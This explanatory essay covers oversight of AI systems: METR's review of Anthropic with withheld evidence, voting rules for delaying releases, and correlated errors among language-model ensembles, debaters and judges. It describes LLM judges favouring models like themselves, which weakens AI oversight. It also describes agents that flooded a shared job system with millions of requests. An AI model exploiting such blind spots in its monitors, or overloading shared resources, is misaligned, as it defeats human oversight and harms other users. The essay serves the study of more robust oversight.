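METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and say which findings depended on that evidence.

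This is much better than a veto, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. If other evaluators repeat METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence, their agreement adds no new evidence, as in a cascade.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too socially close to Anthropic, and that any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the details. METR's frankness about the missing evidence partly answers the worry about closeness. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR's right to publish does not let it stop a release.

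An outside review can also come too late. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated version that anticipated changes to the report. A late review can lead the company to correct its published reasoning and can inform its next decision, but it cannot affect a judgment already made. To protect disagreement before a release, evaluators need to finish before the release date or be able to move it.

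### Who may extend the timetable?

A committee can use one voting rule for its decision and another for asking for more time. Suppose seven reviewers each vote privately on whether to delay a release by three days. If the model has a serious problem, each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing it and voting for a delay. If it has none, each has a 10% chance of voting for a delay anyway. The votes are independent.

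| Votes needed for a delay | Chance of a delay if there is a problem | Chance of a delay if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 52% |
| Two | 84% | 15% |
| Four (a majority) | 29% | 0.3% |

A majority rule would miss most of the problems, because most reviewers would not have noticed them in time. Letting any one reviewer delay a release would catch nearly all of them but hold up half of the sound models. Requiring two votes to delay a release is a reasonable compromise if a three-day delay does much less harm than releasing a faulty model. The committee could still require a majority for its final decision, and could allow only one such delay per release so that two opponents could not block it indefinitely.

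The figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, because reviewers who all rely on the same test results will tend to miss the same problems. If all seven always noticed the same things, the chance of catching a problem would be 40% under any of the three rules.

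## How can a group of AI models keep its members' errors independent?

A group of AI models can avoid copied errors fairly easily by collecting every member's answer before any of them communicate. Errors that the models make separately but have in common are much harder to avoid. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two different ways for a group to fail. In conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's mistakes. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses, so they fail together even if they never communicate.

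### Why ten copies are not ten opinions

Two runs of one model can give different answers because the software chooses each word partly at random. A vote among runs cancels much of this randomness but leaves the model's usual mistakes in place. Suppose that on each of 70 questions out of 100, a model gives the right answer in 80% of its runs. On each of the other 30, it gives the right answer in 20% of its runs and the same wrong answer in the rest. A single run is right 62% of the time on average, and a vote among five runs about 68%. Adding runs cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 70%, because extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win on the 30 hard questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that, as runs are added, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer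 is right.

The usual way to express this loss is the effective number of independent judgements. If n members make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. The correlation is 0 if one member's error says nothing about another's, and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together. The formula comes from averaging estimates. When errors are independent, the average of n estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single one. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the average is only as precise as one from a smaller independent group.

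| Error correlation | 3 members are worth | 10 members are worth | 100 members are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding ninety more brings the total only to about 2.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) extends the formula to groups in which the overlap shrinks as members join. It replaces ρ with c/n^β, where c and β depend on the system. If β is 0, the formula is unchanged, and a group of any size is worth at most 1/c independent agents. If c and β are both 0.5, a hundred agents are worth about 17 independent ones, compared with about 2 if β were 0. A developer could measure a few small groups to find out which case applies before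 paying for a large one.

The formula is exact for averages but only a guide for votes. Consider two groups of three models answering 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Questions on which | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| All three are wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly two are wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Exactly one is wrong | 36 | 12 |
| The majority is wrong | 8 | 24 |

If the errors are spread evenly, every model in both groups is wrong on 20 questions, and every pair is wrong together on 8. The correlation is therefore 0.25 in both groups, and by the formula each group is equivalent to two independent members. Yet the first group's vote is wrong 8% of the time and the second's 24%, compared with 20% for any single member. Voting can work better on open-ended questions than the formula suggests, because models that are wrong may give different answers from one another while those that are right agree.

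The formula is meant for averaged estimates, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies it to rough estimates of quantities by 15 small models. Repeated estimates by one model varied independently around that model's own average, so averaging them cancelled the random part of the error but not the rest. The errors in estimates from different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty such estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

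Copies of one model can fail to outperform a single agent, even when they bet against one another. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model bet on the answers to questions in a market. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Errors of same-model agents had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten agents provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

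*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving each copy of a model a different method, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, did not work on competition mathematics. Choosing a stronger model mattered far more.

Anthropic has seen the same uniformity in agents that had a free choice. When it started 30 agents at the same moment and asked them to build a game together, 18 gave their first branch, a separate working copy of the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no assigned subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". These matching names were harmless, but in another experiment the agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and they all decided to request a slot many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted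 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different instructions and histories and will not all run on its models.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers adjusted for these similarities.

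Shared errors matter when one model checks another's work, because the checker will approve a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models for this reason. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. They then had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy, though this evidence is correlational.

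Three 2026 studies make it possible to apply the formula to mixed groups. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models on 568 questions.

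| Group | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The second row is the most worrying because it concerns recent models from three rival companies. Each model was right between 91% and 93% of the time. A majority of the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent.

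Some of this correlation may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. Suppose three judges each err independently on 5% of questions, and the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions. When the key is wrong, all the judges who answer correctly are marked wrong. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, with errors that correlate at 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed their estimate for the small models, but those models err so often that a few bad labels make little difference. For the strongest models, a faulty key could explain a good part of the 0.56 correlation, though probably not all of it.

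Forecasts have a similar problem, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, who also face surprises, but those figures come from different questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that any such estimate depends on which questions and models a researcher compares. If all the models are alike, their shared mistakes make the questions look hard. A correlation measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to another, so a developer needs to measure it on the work the group will do.

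### How conversation can tip a group

Models that begin with a slight common preference can end up with a strong one after they talk. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, explains this with a model that physicists use for magnets. Let *m* be the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B. In a large group, the next round's value is

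tanh((*Jm* + *h*) / *T*),

where *J* is the strength of conformity, *h* is each agent's own leaning towards A, and *T* is the amount of randomness. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

The group tips when *J* exceeds *T*. If *T* is 1 and *h* is 0.05, agents on their own choose A 52.5% of the time. With that same preference, the group settles with 55% choosing A when *J* is 0.5 and 94% when *J* is 1.5. A preference for the right answer grows in the same way, which is one reason debate sometimes helps.

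Okawa tested the idea on groups of six and ten agents, small enough that the sharp threshold becomes a steep but gradual change. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose investments, and six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of responses. When the models' randomness was low, a modest initial bias became a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The investors concentrated on American shares, and the judges favoured responses written by their own model. Groups with more randomness resisted the bias, and groups of unlike agents shifted to a biased consensus less abruptly. Adding randomness is a limited remedy, because too much would presumably make each agent's answer worse.

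The number of agents matters as well. In Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, published in the journal *PNAS*, randomly paired agents each chose one of two words and scored points if they matched. Every agent remembered only its last five encounters, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole population. Interaction changed the agents' preferences in three ways:

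- It amplified a preference, so that populations nearly always settled on the word that single agents already favoured.
- It created one. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".
- It reversed one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

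Larger populations were more predictable, and above a certain size, every population that reached a consensus reached the same one. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. A trial with five agents may therefore be a poor guide to a system with five hundred. The researchers advise testing a range of sizes, according to City St George's, where two of them work.

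The game has no right answer and rewards agents for matching, so it shows more about how conventions form than about how errors do. Flint and colleagues also simulated the largest populations from the models' recorded word probabilities, though the simulations agreed closely with live runs where they compared the two.

### Keeping first answers apart

In Kaesberg and colleagues' standard set-up, agents speak in turn, so the second sees the first one's answer before giving its own. Having each agent write a separate first draft improved results by up to 3.3%. A second method, which also limited what agents told one another while they revised, improved them by up to 7.4%. Both figures come from older Llama 3 models. Separate drafts add at most one message per agent and may save time, because the agents can write them simultaneously.

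A program can also stop there and count the votes. This requires one answer per agent, and in several of the experiments on debate it did as well as discussion. But a majority vote can be less accurate than the group's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

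If the agents do talk, how they settle on an answer matters more on some tasks than others. Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting beat consensus by 13 points on reasoning, but almost all of that gap came from two of their three tests. On murder mysteries, voting groups scored 54.8% and consensus groups 28.4%, hardly better than a single agent. The two methods did equally well on general multi-step questions. Consensus did better on reading questions that the text did not answer, and stricter consensus did better still. Requiring unanimity may therefore suit a system whose worst mistake is answering when it should not.

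The form of the ballot also affects whether agents reach a decision. When agents could approve any number of answers, they often approved all of them, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

### Choosing unlike members

A different company's name on a model is weak evidence that its errors are different. Hossain and colleagues found that errors of leading models correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, the correlation was only 0.07. Mixing strong and weak models therefore raised the effective number, but did not always improve the vote:

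| Judges | Effective number, first test | Majority right, first test | Effective number, second test | Majority right, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| Those six and five small open models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

In the first test, which compared the general quality of responses, the three best judges did better without the small models. The small models were right only 66% of the time, so their votes added errors as well as independence. In the second test, about safety, the best judges were only slightly more accurate than the small models, and the mixed group did better than the best judges alone. A mixed group is worth the extra answers, eleven here instead of three, when its members are about equally good and fail for different reasons.

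Kohli likewise found that a panel of nine judges did no better than its best member, except for a gain of 0.2 points on one of three datasets. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or combining them in other established ways, recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost through shared errors. But identifying the best model requires enough questions with known answers, and that model may not be the best on the next task.

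A group may also contain near-copies without its designer noticing. Suppose five of nine models are versions of one system and the other four are unrelated. If the five share a mistake, they outvote the other four. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on models that read images as well as text, proposes that each family of models first settle on one answer and that the families then vote. The five versions would then get one vote out of five instead of five out of nine. This helps if the families differ in size and each is right more often than not. The method needs no extra computation, but it discards information if the versions differ more than their names suggest.

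### Controlling what agents read

If agents must exchange answers, the program can make them less likely to defer to each other by removing the labels that show whose answer is whose. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) found that agents often judge an answer by whose it is, and that they deferred to a peer's answer far more often than they clung to their own. Removing the labels takes almost no extra work, and an agent then has to judge all the answers, including its own earlier one, by their content.

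Even with names removed, an agent that reads four identical answers can count them. A program could instead show each different answer once, with the best argument for it. That would discard real evidence if the agents were independent. But if ten agents provide less evidence than two independent ones, the count overstates the evidence, and hiding it loses little. This follows from the measured correlations but still needs a direct test.

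Another approach limits which agents read each other's answers. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are after each round. A small controller uses the scores to decide which peers each agent will read next, and a second controller adjusts how random each agent's next answer will be. Training rewards the controllers only when the final answer is right. On eight tests of mathematics and general questions, Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing debate methods and much lower token use, since each agent reads less.

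The extra work comes earlier, because the controllers must be trained on questions with known answers. They also measure only how similar the answers are, so they cannot distinguish five agents that agree because they are right from five that share a mistake. The method can therefore slow the spread of an error but cannot detect one that all the agents started with.

Keeping a record of minority answers requires only storage. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the right answer was outvoted on about 14% of them. No rule could pick it out automatically. A human reviewer who sees the losing answers and the reasons for them can at least consider the right one, whereas a final report of "unanimous after three rounds" omits it.

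### A rule for when to ask a person

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, propose a stopping rule called conformal social choice. Instead of waiting for the agents to agree, it looks at how strongly the group favours each answer, and it can decline to act. It has four steps:

1. Three different models debate a multiple-choice question. In each round, every model states a probability for every option.
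2. The program averages the three sets of probabilities.
3. Beforehand, the program has run the same debates on questions with known answers and noted the probability the group gave to the right one. It sets a threshold low enough that the right answer clears it about 95% of the time.
4. On a new question, the program keeps every option above the threshold. If one is left, it acts on that answer. If several are left, it refers the question to a person, with the list. If none is left, a person reviews the whole question.

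Suppose the threshold is 20%. If the group gives A 85%, B 10% and C 5%, only A is above the threshold, so the system acts. If it gives A 70%, B 25% and C 5%, both A and B are above the threshold, so this rule sends them to a person, whereas a majority rule would choose A.

The threshold depends on how reliable the group's confidence has been. By the last round, the threshold was 26% in mathematics but only 0.3% in law, because the group had often given the right legal answer almost no chance. In law, nearly seven of the ten options remained on average, and the system could settle only 6% of the questions on its own.

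If new questions resemble the old ones, the method guarantees that the right answer will be among the survivors at least 95% of the time, averaged over all questions. A lone survivor may still be right less often than that. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round with one survivor.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 4,158 questions in eight subjects, with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and 23.9% of those ended in a unanimous wrong answer. Across all the questions, 586 debates ended in a unanimous wrong answer. The rule would have referred 81.9% of these to a person, along with 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous answers that were right.

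The rule therefore catches roughly 480 errors and makes 1,095 needless referrals, or about 3.3 reviews for each error caught. If the reviewers always find the right answer, the rule is worth using when preventing an error is worth more than the effort of 3.3 reviews. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 130 hours. When time is short, the rule may shift the time pressure from the models to the reviewers, and a hurried reviewer may approve whatever the group preferred.

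The overall catch rate also overstates how well the rule works, because in law it flagged nearly every unanimous answer, right or wrong. Excluding law, the rule caught about 76% of the errors and referred 25% of the right answers. In mathematics it caught only 4 of 35 errors.

Simpler rules did about as well as the conformal rule. A system that acted only when the average probability of its favourite answer reached 95% would have flagged 79.4% of the unanimous errors and 26.8% of the right answers. Disagreement among the models' first answers was also a fair warning sign. Of the 586 wrong agreements, 469 began with a disagreement, so referring every question on which the models first differed would have caught 80% of them. By the same figures, it would also have referred between 39% and 44% of the right agreements. This check needs three model calls per question, compared with twelve for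 the full debate. The conformal rule adds the guarantee and the list of surviving answers, but it works only with a fixed set of options and a set of questions with known answers.

### When everyone is wrong from the start

In the other 117 wrong agreements, all three models agreed from the start. An alarm triggered by disagreement cannot catch these, however carefully the program keeps the first answers secret.

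Adding models to a group helps less than one would expect. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9%. Nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never have all been wrong together. "Wrong" here means differing from the majority of 100 people, and some items were matters of interpretation, so the rate may be lower on questions of fact.

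A person can estimate how often unanimous answers are wrong by checking a random sample of them. A sample of 50 will contain at least one error more than 99% of the time if 9% of unanimous answers are wrong, but will usually contain none if 1% are wrong. The audit takes a few hours and helps the organisation decide how far to trust unanimity, but it will not find errors outside the sample.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers, because adding agents cannot remove a bias they share. An audit can expose a bad step that doesn't show up in a vote. But an auditor that is also a language model may accept the same bad step, as the judges in Goel and colleagues' study did with models like themselves.

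Checks on a group's answer work better when they fail for different reasons than the models do. A program can run the agents' code, recompute a sum or look up a statute they cited. Three models that share a false belief about Colombian law will agree about it in every round, but looking up the law can still reveal the mistake. When no such check exists, the closest substitute is a person who has not seen the group's answer. Asking for that person's answer before showing them the consensus takes no longer than asking afterwards.
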